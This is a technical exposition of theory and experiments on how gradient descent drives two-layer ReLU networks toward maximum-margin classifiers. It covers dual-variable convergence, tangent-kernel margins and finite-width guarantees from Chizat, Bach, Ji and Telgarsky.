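The experiments compare two ways of training a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units. When gradient descent trains both layers, the theory predicts that it leads to the maximum-margin classifier for the variation norm. When it trains only the output layer, it leads to the maximum-margin classifier for the kernel norm.

Chizat and Bach built the data so that the class depends on only two input coordinates. In these two coordinates the inputs fall into nine disks on a three-by-three grid. Each disk has radius $1/8$, and neighbouring centres are $3/8$ apart, which leaves a gap of $1/8$ between disks. Each disk receives one of the two classes at random. All other coordinates are noise, uniform between $-1/2$ and $1/2$.

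On four random training sets with only the two relevant coordinates, training both layers gave a boundary made of straight segments, as one expects from a solution with few distinct neurons. Training only the output layer gave a smooth, curved boundary.

With noise coordinates added, training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer. Chizat and Bach measured this in two series of experiments, averaging over 20 runs in each. One varied the number of examples in 15 dimensions, and the other varied the dimension with 256 examples. The test error with both layers trained still depended on the dimension, which is consistent with the bound because the length $R$ of the inputs grows like $\sqrt d$ as noise coordinates are added.

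A third series tested the corollary by measuring how the final margin depends on width. With 256 examples in 15 dimensions, they trained networks of many widths, 30 times each, with fresh data each time, and recorded the normalised margin at the end of training. The agreement with the theory is only qualitative, because nobody knows an efficient way to compute $\gamma_1$ in 15 dimensions, so the experiments cannot show how close the margin comes to it. The agreement is still informative, since the experiments use ReLU networks of finite width on finite training sets, which neither theorem covers.

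### A run that follows two margins in turn

The theorem places no condition on the size of the initial weights, but their size strongly affects early training. Chizat and Bach showed this on two-dimensional data with a ReLU network whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 40.

With weights of this size, tiny changes can alter the predictions. The gradient of $\phi$ has degree 1 in the weights, so it is of order 40, and changing each weight by an amount of order $1/40$, or about one part in 1,600, changes the output by an amount of order 1. Early in training, the network therefore behaves almost exactly like its linearisation, which treats the output as a linear function of the weights around their initial values. This is called *lazy training*. The linearised model is a kernel classifier. Its kernel, the *tangent kernel*, differs from the kernel for training only the output layer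 because it also includes the gradients with respect to the input weights.

Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that the linearised model converges in direction to its maximum-margin classifier, which reaches the tangent-kernel margin. In the run, the full network followed this path at first and came close to the same classifier. But the weights keep growing, and eventually they move too far from their initial values for the linear approximation to hold. The neurons then began to change direction, and the network approached the maximum-margin classifier for the variation norm. The first phase was visible only because the initial step size was small, inversely proportional to the scale of the initial weights.

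The run helps explain Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which unregularised networks with large initial weights still resembled kernel classifiers after 20,000 steps. Such a network may be converging to the global maximum margin but still be in its first phase when training stops. Its test error at that point depends on the tangent kernel, which the 2020 theorem does not cover.

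## Whether the dual variables converge

The 2020 theorem assumes that both the dual variables and the normalised distribution of neurons converge during training, and Chizat and Bach left both questions open. For a linear classifier trained with the exponential loss on finitely many examples, a short argument shows that the dual variables always converge. The argument fails for networks because the neurons move. In many cases, though, if the normalised distribution converges, the dual variables must converge too.

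### Comparing two neurons

We keep the exponential loss and the logarithmic clock of the previous section. Let $m_i(\eta) = y_i\phi(\eta, x_i)$ be the margin that a single neuron of length 1 in direction $\eta$ gives example $i$. For two neurons $w_j$ and $w_k$ with directions $\eta_j$ and $\eta_k$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\|w_j\|^2}{\|w_k\|^2} = 4\sum_i q_i(t)\,\big[m_i(\eta_j) - m_i(\eta_k)\big].$$

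Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, identifies this ratio as the core of the 2020 proof. If the dual variables converge, the right-hand side eventually keeps the same sign for any two directions with different limiting scores. The neuron with the higher score then grows exponentially relative to the other.

In the two-input example, a neuron along the first input gives margins of 0.25 and 0, and a neuron along the second gives 0 and 0.25, so the right-hand side is $q_1 - q_2$. If the dual variables stayed at 0.6 and 0.4 for 20 units of time, the first neuron would grow by a factor of $e^4 \approx 55$ relative to the second.

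Suppose instead that they alternated between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), in phases lasting 5, 10, 20 and so on. The first neuron would lead by a factor of 55 after the first phase, the second by 55 after the next, and the first by about 160,000 after the third. The lead would keep switching between the two neurons, so the normalised distribution would have no limit.

These two neurons cannot behave this way. If the first held 98 units of mass and the second 2, the margins would be 24.5 and 0.5. The first example's dual variable would then be about $e^{-24}$ times the second's, and the second neuron would catch up. The difficulty comes from neurons that turn and affect several examples at once. By the time an example regains its dual weight, the neurons that were active on it may point elsewhere. Telgarsky says a proof must handle the possibility of such oscillation.

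### Dual variables of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the weights behave as $\hat w\log t + \rho(t)$, where $\hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i$ is the hard-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues also determined the limit of the remainder $\rho(t)$ for almost all datasets whose support vectors span the data. It converges to a vector $\tilde w$ that satisfies

$$\eta\, e^{-\tilde w\cdot z_i} = \alpha_i$$

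for every support vector, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss on support vector $i$ is therefore close to $\alpha_i/(\eta t)$, and its dual variable tends to $\alpha_i/\sum_j\alpha_j$. Since $\sum_j\alpha_j = \|\hat w\|^2 = 1/\gamma^2$, the limit is $\gamma^2\alpha_i$.

In degenerate datasets, some example lies exactly on the margin but has $\alpha_i = 0$. Two signed examples are enough to show what happens: $z_1 = (1, 0)$ and $z_2 = (1, 1)$. The hard-margin solution is $\hat w = (1, 0)$, which gives both examples a margin of 1 but equals $z_1$ alone, so $\alpha_2 = 0$. Gradient flow from the origin satisfies

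$$\frac{dw_2}{dw_1} = \frac{1}{e^{w_2} + 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{w_2} + w_2 = w_1 + 1.$$

The first weight grows like $\log t$ and the second like $\log\log t$, a rate that Soudry and colleagues allow for the remainder in degenerate cases. The second example's dual variable, $q_2 = 1/(1 + e^{w_2})$, is about 0.10 when $w_1 = 10$, which takes roughly 20,000 units of ordinary time, and about 0.01 when $w_1 = 100$, which takes more than $10^{43}$.

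The dual variables thus converge to (1, 0), but very slowly. The dataset is also exceptional, because moving $z_2$ to $(0.99, 1)$ makes $\alpha_2$ positive, and moving it to $(1.01, 1)$ takes it off the margin.

### What the primal-dual analysis proves

Let $v(q) = \sum_i q_i z_i$ be the weighted average of the signed examples, and let $f(q) = \tfrac12\|v(q)\|^2$. The smallest value of $\|v(q)\|$ equals the largest margin, as shown in the first section. In their 2019 paper, Ji and Telgarsky proved that gradient descent on the weights makes the dual variables follow mirror descent on $f$, a variant of gradient descent that measures distance in a way suited to the problem.

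For the exponential loss, *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) identifies this distance as the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The key inequality is easy to derive for gradient flow. The weights have velocity $v(q)$ on the logarithmic clock, so the margin of example $i$ grows at the rate $z_i\cdot v(q)$. For any fixed set of shares $p$,

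$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p\,\|\,q) = v(p)\cdot v(q) - \|v(q)\|^2 \;\le\; f(p) - f(q).$$

If the weights start at zero, all dual variables start at $1/n$, and the divergence is at most $\ln n$. Ji and Telgarsky's discrete version of the inequality then shows that $f(q)$ comes within $\ln n/\sum_j\hat\eta_j$ of its minimum, where $\hat\eta_j$ is the step size times the loss at step $j$. They also proved that $v(q)$ converges.

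Their theorems don't state that $q$ itself converges, because different shares can have the same average. Take the four signed examples $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their shortest average is $(1, 0)$, which can come from equal shares on the first two examples, equal shares on the last two, or infinitely many other choices. The limit of $v(q)$ therefore does not determine which of these the dual variables approach, or whether they converge at all.

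The same inequality nevertheless closes this gap:

1. The possible shares form a closed and bounded set, so along some sequence of times $q$ approaches a limit $q^*$. Since $f(q)$ tends to its minimum, $q^*$ is a minimiser.
2. Put $p = q^*$ in the inequality. No other shares have a lower $f$, so $D(q^*\,\|\,q)$ never increases.
3. The divergence tends to zero along the chosen sequence. As it never increases, it tends to zero as $t\to\infty$, and hence $q\to q^*$.

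The dual variables therefore converge for every finite separable dataset, including degenerate ones. The same result holds for gradient descent under Ji and Telgarsky's step-size conditions. The argument should also extend to the logistic loss, because the difference between the logistic and exponential losses shrinks fast enough that its total effect is finite.

In 2022, Telgarsky called dual convergence open "even for linear predictors in general settings", without naming the settings. The argument above settles the case of finitely many examples and the exponential loss. It doesn't cover a continuous distribution of inputs, which the ReLU version of the 2020 theorem uses. With $n$ examples, the divergence between uniform shares and a limit concentrated on one example is $\ln n$, which goes to infinity as $n$ grows. With a continuous distribution, the divergence is infinite if the limit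 is concentrated on isolated inputs, so the inequality no longer gives a bound.

### Why the argument fails for networks

In a network, the margin of example $i$ grows at the rate $\sum_j K_{ij}(t)\,q_j$, where

$$K_{ij}(t) = \int \nabla m_i(\eta)\cdot\nabla m_j(\eta)\,d\nu_t(\eta).$$

For a linear classifier, the matrix $K$ has the constant entries $z_i\cdot z_j$. The calculation for networks gives

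$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p\,\|\,q) \;\le\; \tfrac12\,p^\top K(t)\,p - \tfrac12\,q^\top K(t)\,q.$$

The objective and its minimiser now change whenever neurons turn or grow. There may be no fixed $p$ that keeps the right-hand side negative throughout training, so step 2 of the proof fails. Ji and Telgarsky listed the extension of their analysis to homogeneous networks as an open problem and pointed to the dual convergence assumption in Chizat and Bach's theorem.

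### Whether either assumption implies the other

As the previous section explained, dual convergence guarantees the largest margin even if the normalised distribution keeps moving. If only one distribution attains that margin, the normalised distribution must converge to it, but several distributions can attain it.

For a squared ReLU network without thresholds and the four inputs $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$, all with label $+1$, setting each dual variable to 1/4 gives every direction with a positive output weight the score $\tfrac14(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = \tfrac14$. Positive neurons spread evenly around the circle give every example a normalised margin of 1/4, the largest possible. Two positive neurons of equal mass at 45 and 225 degrees give the same margins. The two networks' outputs can still differ on new inputs. For an input of length 1 at 135 degrees, the first outputs 0.25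 and the second outputs 0.

Even if the dual variables converge, the network can still drift slowly between such solutions. The ratio of two neurons' masses depends on the integral of the difference between the dual variables and their limits. If this difference shrinks like $1/t$ on the logarithmic clock, as $q_2$ does in the degenerate linear example, the integral grows like $\log t$ and the masses can keep shifting.

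Convergence of the normalised margins does not by itself determine the dual variables of examples that tie for the smallest margin, because tiny differences in normalised margins have a large effect on the dual variables once the total mass is large. With a total mass of 1,000, a gap of 0.001 between two normalised margins makes one dual variable 2.7 times the other, and reversing the gap reverses the ratio.

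The inequality for networks supplies the missing step in many cases. Dividing $K(t)$ by the total mass gives a matrix $\bar K(t)$ that depends only on the normalised distribution. If that distribution converges and $\phi$ has continuous gradients, $\bar K(t)$ tends to a limit $\bar K$. Suppose also that a single set of shares $q^*$ minimises $q^\top\bar K q$, and that the total mass does not shrink towards zero. Late in training, whenever $q$ is outside a small neighbourhood of $q^*$, the divergence $D(q^*\,\|\,q)$ falls at a rate proportional to the mass, so $q$ must enter the neighbourhood. If $q$ leaves again, the divergence is already small and falls further, so $q$ stays close to $q^*$. Since the neighbourhood can be as small as we like, $q$ converges to $q^*$.

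Under these conditions, the theorem's assumption about the dual variables follows from its assumption about the distribution. The condition on $\bar K$ can fail when more examples tie for the smallest margin than there are weights in the surviving neurons. In that case, small changes in the distribution could move the dual variables from one minimiser to another.

### Convergence at infinite width

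Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 theorem on directional convergence would supply the missing assumption if it extended to infinite width. But its proof relies on definable functions, which have finitely many variables, and the inequality that bounds the distance travelled can weaken as variables are added.

A simple bowl shows how this can happen. Let

$$F(x) = \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^N \frac{x_k^2}{k^2}.$$

The squared slope is at least $2F/N^2$, so a gradient flow that starts at height $F_0$ travels at most $N\sqrt{2F_0}$. This proves that the flow converges for every finite $N$. The bound goes to infinity as $N$ grows, even though the flow still converges because each coordinate decays to zero. Similarly, a bound on distance that holds for networks of each finite width can be useless in the infinite-width limit.

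We also can't prove convergence at each width and then let the width grow, because finite networks follow the infinite one only over a fixed time span. Directional convergence has therefore been proved for finite networks, which lack full support, but not for infinite networks, which have full support.

### A method from Gaussian mixtures

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved convergence for a related flow in *Convergence and Global Optimality of Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao Descent for Gaussian Mixtures*. They model $N$ observations as draws from normal distributions with unknown centres, and look for the distribution of centres that makes the observations most likely. Each step of the algorithm moves the centres uphill on a function that depends on the current distribution, then increases the mass where the function is high. Neurons on the sphere likewise move towards higher scores and gain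 mass at a rate set by the score.

Earlier work by Yan, Wang and Rigollet had proved that the limit is optimal if the algorithm starts with full support and converges, but left convergence open. Wang and colleagues proved convergence for any data, any starting distribution and any sufficiently small fixed step. The argument runs as follows:

1. The loss depends on the distribution only through $N$ numbers, the likelihoods of the observations.
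2. The mass outside a certain fixed ball tends to zero, and the error from discarding it is small enough to control.
3. For the remaining mass, one can find a distribution on at most $N+2$ points with the same likelihoods and the same contribution to the speed at which the loss falls.
4. All these small distributions lie in one closed and bounded set of finite dimension, on which the loss is an analytic function. A classical inequality of Łojasiewicz then bounds the slope from below with the same constants everywhere near the limiting loss.
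5. The bound carries over to the original distributions. They travel a finite total distance and so converge.

The small distributions only serve to prove the inequality. Those for successive steps need not be close to each other.

Much of this argument applies to wide networks. The training loss depends on the neurons only through $n$ margins, and step 2 is unnecessary because the sphere is already bounded. By the same reasoning as in step 3, a network of at most $n+3$ neurons, regardless of the original network's width, can reproduce the total mass, the margins, and the two integrals that measure how fast neurons turn and grow.

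Step 4 is the obstacle because the total mass of the neurons grows without bound. In the original weights, the loss is a fixed function on an unbounded set. Normalising makes the set bounded, but the smoothed margin then changes with the mass and approaches the minimum margin over examples, which has kinks. The constants in the inequality could therefore get worse as the mass grows.

Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 inequalities for finite networks do allow unbounded weights, so one could try to apply them to the network of $n+3$ neurons. They would have to hold at every such network with large weights and a smoothed margin close to its limit, not just along one training path, because the small network can change abruptly during training. If they do, this would prove that the normalised distribution converges at infinite width, at least for activations such as squared ReLU.

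A penalty on the weights avoids the problem of growing mass. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 theorem by Isobe showing that training a wide network with an $L^2$ penalty converges to a critical point. The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the inequality.

Wang and colleagues also show that convergence does not guarantee an optimal limit. They start the algorithm from centres drawn at random from three observations near the corners of a certain equilateral triangle. As the number of centres grows, the probability of converging to a suboptimal solution tends to one. Each centre starts at one of these three points, so extra centres add no new positions, as with the million neurons on the bisector.

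In another example, the starting distribution is Gaussian, so it has full support, but the algorithm moves centres without changing their mass. Some mass then collects and stays at the middle of the triangle, which is a local but not a global maximum. Neurons on the sphere would face the same problem if they could turn but not grow. In the two-input example, the neurons that turn towards the bisector lose their share of the mass only because the others grow faster.

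## Finite width and fixed neuron directions, 2020 to 2022

An infinitely wide network always has neurons near the best directions, but a finite network may have none there, or the ones it has may later turn away. Between 2020 and 2022, three papers proved guarantees for finite networks without assuming dual convergence. Most of these guarantees limit how far the neurons turn, and a margin close to the global maximum then requires a number of neurons exponential in the input dimension. When Telgarsky let the neurons turn freely, he needed far fewer of them but could guarantee only a much smaller margin.

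### Squared ReLU networks that still cover the sphere

Ji and Telgarsky derived their 2020 guarantee from directional convergence and alignment. Their network has squared ReLU neurons, half with output weight $+1$ and half with $-1$, and only the input weights $w_j$ train. The inputs have length at most 1, and the network already classifies the training data correctly.

Alignment holds for each neuron as well as for the whole network, so every neuron that keeps a positive share of the squared weight norm ends with the same score, which equals the final margin. Redistributing the squared norm among these neurons' final directions therefore cannot increase the margin, but the margin is still poor if those directions are poor.

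To compare the margin with the global maximum $\gamma_1$, Ji and Telgarsky assume that at some time $t_0$ and for some $\varepsilon > 0$ two things hold:

- Every point on the sphere has a positive neuron and a negative neuron within distance $\varepsilon$. This is the covering condition proper.
- Every neuron's direction is already within $\varepsilon$ of its final direction.

The final margin is then at least $\gamma_1 - 4\varepsilon$. The proof starts from an infinitely wide network with margin $\gamma_1$ and moves each piece of its mass to the nearest neuron of the right sign. A neuron's output on any input changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so this lowers the margin by at most $2\varepsilon$. Moving the neurons from their directions at $t_0$ to their final ones lowers it by at most another $2\varepsilon$.

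The covering condition alone requires an enormous width. A cap of radius $\varepsilon$ takes up at most a fraction $\tfrac12\varepsilon^{d-1}$ of the sphere, so covering the sphere takes at least $2\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ neurons of each sign. In 20 dimensions with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $2\times10^{19}$ neurons per sign, and the guarantee still allows a loss of 0.4.

The extra assumption about final directions is the more serious problem, because it concerns the rest of training and nobody can check it at $t_0$. It also conflicts with gradient flow's usual tendency to gather neurons in a few directions. For example, suppose the two inputs 140 degrees apart both have label $+1$, and the squared ReLU neurons start symmetrically about the bisector but not on it. Every positive neuron that is active on an input then turns towards one of the two inputs. The bisector ends up 70 degrees, or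 a distance of 1.15, from the nearest final direction of a positive neuron. The two conditions together require this distance to be at most $2\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.57. The guarantee then subtracts 2.3 from a largest margin of 0.5, although gradient flow does reach 0.5 here.

In this example, a neuron's final direction is the direction it approaches, even if its share of the mass vanishes. Ji and Telgarsky instead assign the zero vector to such a neuron. A unit vector is at distance 1 from zero, so their condition with $\varepsilon < 1$ would rule out any neuron whose share vanishes. The bound also holds under the looser definition used here, by the potential argument that Telgarsky later used for fixed directions.

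### Neurons that change only in length

Chizat and Bach removed turning from the model altogether. In one part of their 2020 paper, each neuron has the form $w_j = r_j\theta_j$, where the direction $\theta_j$ stays at its initial value and only the length $r_j \ge 0$ trains. With $z_{ij} = y_i\phi(\theta_j, x_i)$, the margin of example $i$ in a network of $k$ neurons is

$$m_i = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k z_{ij}\,r_j^2.$$

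The margin is linear in the masses $a_j = r_j^2/k$, so the problem is convex in them. In the time units used for wide networks, each step of gradient ascent on $\log(1/R)$ with step size $\eta$ multiplies the length $r_j$ by $1 + 2\eta s_j$, where $s_j = \sum_i q_i z_{ij}$ is the neuron's score. For small $\eta$, each step therefore multiplies the mass $a_j$ by about $e^{4\eta s_j}$.

After division by the total mass $\beta$, this is a step of mirror ascent on the shares $\bar a_j = a_j/\beta$, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. The objective it ascends is a smoothed margin,

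$$G_\beta(\bar a) = -\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\beta\sum_j z_{ij}\bar a_j}\Big),$$

which is concave in $\bar a$ and within $\log n/\beta$ of the true normalised margin. Because $\beta$ grows during training, the objective changes at every step. The method is therefore *online* mirror ascent, whose standard error bounds allow for a changing objective.

Chizat and Bach start all neurons at the same length and use steps of size $1/(16Z\sqrt{t+1})$, where $Z$ is the largest $|z_{ij}|$. The best normalised margin among the first $t$ iterates is then at least

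$$\gamma^{(k)} - \frac{Z\,(8\log k + \log t + 1)}{\sqrt t} - \frac{4B\log n}{\sqrt t},$$

where $\gamma^{(k)}$ is the largest margin that any distribution of mass over the fixed directions can reach. The constant $B$ is finite if $\gamma^{(k)}$ is positive, but the bound on $B$ goes to infinity as $\gamma^{(k)}$ goes to zero. The error therefore shrinks like $\log t/\sqrt t$. Earlier work by Gunasekar and colleagues had shown convergence for this model without a rate.

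For ReLU neurons with balanced layers and inputs of length 1, $Z$ is at most 0.5. With 1,000 neurons, the first error term falls below 0.05 after about 480,000 steps. When a linear classifier is trained with constant steps on the loss itself, its error shrinks only like $1/\log t$. Steps on $\log(1/R)$ are faster because each one is a step on the loss made larger by a factor of $1/R$.

The result depends on the output being linear in the squared lengths $r_j^2$. If only the output weights train, the output is linear in $r_j$ instead, and a neuron's growth no longer depends on its current size. The limit is then the maximum-margin classifier for the kernel norm, and Chizat and Bach show that gradient ascent with suitably large steps approaches it at a rate of $1/\sqrt t$. With squared lengths, large neurons gain mass faster than small ones with the same score, which favours solutions with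 few distinct neurons.

A network that can choose its neurons' directions needs at most $n$ neurons to reach the global maximum margin, but one whose directions are fixed in advance may need exponentially many in the input dimension. Chizat and Bach cite lower bounds of this kind by Barron. As the number of uniformly spread directions grows, $\gamma^{(k)}$ tends to $\gamma_1$, but their result gives no width at which the two are close.

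### A potential that works for all dual variables

Telgarsky gave such a width in 2022. His network has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^k a_j\max(0,\, b_j\,v_j\cdot x),$$

where the $v_j$ are random unit vectors that never change, and the two numbers $a_j$ and $b_j$ train. Both start at $+k^{-1/4}$ or $-k^{-1/4}$ at random. Gradient flow on the exponential loss preserves $a_j^2 = b_j^2$, so each neuron again has a fixed direction and one changing mass, $M_j = a_j^2 + b_j^2$.

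The theorem compares this network with a reference network of $r$ neurons that have unit directions $\beta_\ell$ and output weights $\alpha_\ell$ with $\sum_\ell|\alpha_\ell| = 1$. The reference network gives every example a margin of at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}}$. If the trained network is wide enough, then for each $\ell$ it has a neuron whose direction $u_\ell$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\beta_\ell$ and whose output weight has the sign of $\alpha_\ell$. We write $M_\ell$ for the mass of that neuron.

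The proof of the 2020 theorem compares a good neuron with a bad one, a comparison that can keep reversing if the dual variables oscillate. Telgarsky replaces the bad neuron with the whole network and the good neuron with a fixed weighted combination of the $r$ neurons near the reference directions. In logarithmic time his potential is, up to a constant factor,

$$\Phi = \sum_{\ell=1}^r |\alpha_\ell|\log M_\ell.$$

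It changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = 2\sum_i q_i\, y_i\sum_{\ell=1}^r \alpha_\ell\max(0,\, u_\ell\cdot x_i) \;\ge\; 2(\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}} - \varepsilon).$$

The inner sum, multiplied by $y_i$, is nearly the margin that the reference network gives example $i$. That margin is at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}}$ for every example, so the bound holds for any dual variables, whether or not they converge.

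The total mass $M$ limits how fast $\Phi$ can grow. A weighted average of the logarithms of individual masses never exceeds $\log M$. With $\bar\gamma$ the normalised margin, the total mass satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log M \;\le\; 4\Big(\bar\gamma + \frac{\log n}{M}\Big).$$

If $\bar\gamma$ stayed below $(\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}} - \varepsilon)/2$ by some fixed amount, $\Phi$ would eventually overtake $\log M$, which is impossible. The margin must therefore approach at least $(\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}} - \varepsilon)/2$.

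In the two-input example, the combination removes the effect of oscillation. The reference network puts half its mass along each input, so $\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}} = 0.5$. A neuron of length 1 along an input gives that input a margin of 0.5 when its layers are balanced, so the logarithms of the two neurons' masses grow at rates $2q_1$ and $2q_2$. Each rate may swing between 0 and 2, but the average of the two is always 1. The total mass therefore grows at least as fast as $e^t$, up to a constant factor, and the margin tends to 0.25, the largest possible.

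### Half of the global maximum

Telgarsky's theorem takes $\varepsilon = \gamma_{\mathrm{gl}}/2$. If the width satisfies

$$k \;\ge\; 2\Big(\frac{4}{\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}}}\Big)^d\ln\frac r\delta,$$

then with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$ over the random start, the normalised margin eventually reaches and keeps at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}}/4$.

A factor of two in this apparent fourfold gap comes from normalisation. The reference margin is measured per unit of mass, while the trained network's margin is measured per unit of squared weight norm, which halves even the best possible value. The theorem thus guarantees at least half of the global maximum.

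The remaining factor of two comes from the choice of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = \gamma_{\mathrm{gl}}/10$, the same argument gives 90% of the global maximum but requires $5^d$ times as many neurons, or about $10^{14}$ times as many in 20 dimensions. At the stated width, Telgarsky's guarantee therefore reaches the global maximum only up to a constant factor, though adding neurons can bring that factor as close to 1 as desired.

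Chizat and Bach's result for fixed directions already needed neither infinite width nor dual convergence. It also covers discrete steps and gives a convergence rate, whereas Telgarsky's theorem covers gradient flow and gives no convergence time. Telgarsky adds the connection to the global maximum at a stated finite width, and a bound on test error of order $\ln(n)^3/(n\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}}^2)$, plus a small term for the failure probability. His covering argument also bounds the $\gamma^{(k)}$ in Chizat and Bach's result from below, so the two results combine well.

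### Turning neurons in well-separated clusters

The potential argument also works for some networks whose neurons change direction. Telgarsky considers an ordinary ReLU network with both layers trained on data in $r$ tight clusters. Each cluster lies in a narrow cone around a unit vector $\beta_\ell$, and a neuron that points along $\beta_\ell$ is inactive on all other clusters. He links this setting to *neural collapse*, the tendency of a trained network's internal representations to gather into one tight group per class.

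In this setting, a neuron that starts close to $\beta_\ell$ with the right output sign stays close, because the other clusters exert no force on it and its own cluster pulls it inwards. The proof therefore replaces the mass of a single neuron in $\Phi$ with the total mass of the neurons near $\beta_\ell$, a region that neurons can enter but not leave.

If every example in a cluster has a margin of at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{nc}}$ along its $\beta_\ell$, the final normalised margin is at least $(\gamma_{\mathrm{nc}} - \varepsilon)/(8r)$, where $\varepsilon$ now also measures how narrow and well separated the cones are. A network with one neuron per cluster has a margin of $\gamma_{\mathrm{nc}}/r$ per unit of mass, or $\gamma_{\mathrm{nc}}/(2r)$ per unit of squared norm, which is about four times the guarantee. The required width, $2(2/\varepsilon)^d\ln(r/\delta)$, again grows exponentially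 with the dimension. The theorem does not show that all neurons end up along the $\beta_\ell$, and Telgarsky notes that they may not, because gradient flow can find a solution with a larger margin.

### The tangent-kernel margin

To avoid exponential width, Telgarsky compared the network with its tangent kernel instead of the best network. The comparison asks how much a small, coordinated change to the random initial weights raises every example's margin. Let $w = (a, v)$ be a random neuron, where $a$ is standard normal and the $d$ entries of $v$ are normal with variance $1/d$, and let $m_i(w)$ be the margin that the neuron gives example $i$. The tangent-kernel margin is at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}$ if there is a rule $\theta$ that assigns each neuron a displacement of bounded length, and none to neurons longer than 2, such that

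$$\min_i\ \mathbb E_w\big[\theta(w)\cdot\nabla m_i(w)\big] \;\ge\; \gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}.$$

On linearly separable data, this margin is at least 1/32 of the best linear margin, so comparing with the kernel loses only a constant factor.

The theorem applies to ordinary ReLU networks with both layers trained from random initial weights of a standard size, and to the exponential and logistic losses. The width must be at least

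$$k \;\ge\; \Big(\frac{640\ln(n/\delta)}{\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}}\Big)^2,$$

which depends on the input dimension only through $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}$. With probability at least $1 - 15\delta$, gradient flow then reaches a normalised smoothed margin of at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}^2/4096$ and never falls below it again.

The proof has the following steps.

1. Move each initial neuron $w_j$ by $\theta(w_j)/\sqrt k$. This combined displacement has length at most 2 and raises every example's margin at a rate of at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}\sqrt k/2$. The rate holds as long as the weights are within $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}\sqrt k/32$ of where they started.
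2. Because the displacement helps every example, it helps any weighted average of them. Whatever the dual variables are, the gradient of the smoothed margin, before division by the squared norm, has length at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}\sqrt k/4$.
3. By time $n$, the network classifies all the data correctly and its weights have moved by at most $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}\sqrt k/80$. On the way from there to distance $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}\sqrt k/32$, the unnormalised margin gains at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}^2k/256$.
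4. The squared norm is then at most $16k$, which gives the ratio $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}^2/4096$. From this point on, Lyu and Li's theorem keeps the smoothed margin from falling.

Like the potential $\Phi$, step 2 removes the need for dual convergence by using a single direction of improvement for all examples. The argument also extends beyond lazy training. The weights move by a distance proportional to $\sqrt k$, whereas in the standard tangent-kernel analysis this distance stays bounded as the width grows.

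The introduction to Telgarsky's paper gives the margin as $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}/4096$, but his theorem proves this value only at one moment, and only after rescaling the weights. The initial input weights have a norm of about $\sqrt k$ and the output weights a norm of about 1. Multiplying the input weights by $\sqrt{\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}}$ and dividing the output weights by $\sqrt{\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}}$ leaves the function unchanged but shrinks the total norm. The rescaled weights do not lie on the path of gradient flow, so Lyu and Li's theorem does not guarantee their margin afterwards. The lasting guarantee is $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}}^2/4096$, which is 0.0000024 for $\gamma_{\mathrm{ntk}} = 0.1$.

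These numbers are tiny, but they depend only on the data, whereas the lower bound from Lyu and Li's theorem alone can be arbitrarily close to zero.

A trained network can also move well away from the tangent-kernel solution. Ji and Telgarsky trained a squared ReLU network of 10,000 neurons on two-dimensional data. When it first classified every example correctly, its predictions already differed visibly from those of the maximum-margin classifier for the tangent kernel, and they kept changing with further training.

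### Escape from some poor stationary points

A lower bound on the margin, set by the data, rules out any KKT point with a smaller margin. Telgarsky used this to show that wide networks escape some KKT points. In his construction, all examples have label $+1$ and length 1, and most lie in two narrow cones that point in nearly opposite directions. He adds one more example, placed so that a linear classifier can still classify every example correctly, but only with a margin $\hat\gamma$ that can be made arbitrarily small.

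A ReLU network whose neurons all point along this linear classifier is a KKT point at any width. Two neurons with different directions achieve a much larger margin, which does not shrink with $\hat\gamma$. This keeps the tangent-kernel margin above $1/(64\sqrt d)$. If $\hat\gamma$ is small enough, a sufficiently wide network trained by gradient flow must therefore end with a larger margin than the linear solution. The two-neuron example of Vardi and colleagues shows that some condition on the width or initialization is necessary.

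The escape result rules out only stationary points with very small margins. In two dimensions, a tangent-kernel margin of $1/(64\sqrt 2)$ guarantees a final margin of only $3\times10^{-8}$, and even a tangent-kernel margin of 1 would guarantee only 0.00024. In the two-input example, the bisector network has a margin of 0.171, so Telgarsky's theorem cannot rule it out, although the largest possible margin is 0.25.

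### Learning the parity of two bits

The difference between the tangent-kernel margin and the global maximum is clearest on *2-sparse parity*. The inputs are the $2^d$ vectors in which each entry is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. The label is $+1$ if two particular entries have the same sign and $-1$ otherwise. The network has to learn from the examples which two entries determine the label.

Take the first two entries as the relevant ones. Four neurons solve the task, with directions $(\pm1, \pm1, 0, \dots, 0)/\sqrt2$, output weight $+1/4$ where the two signs agree and $-1/4$ where they differ. Each input activates exactly one neuron, with an inner product of $\sqrt{2/d}$. The margin per unit of mass is therefore

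$$\gamma_{\mathrm{gl}} \;\ge\; \frac14\sqrt{\frac2d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8d}}.$$

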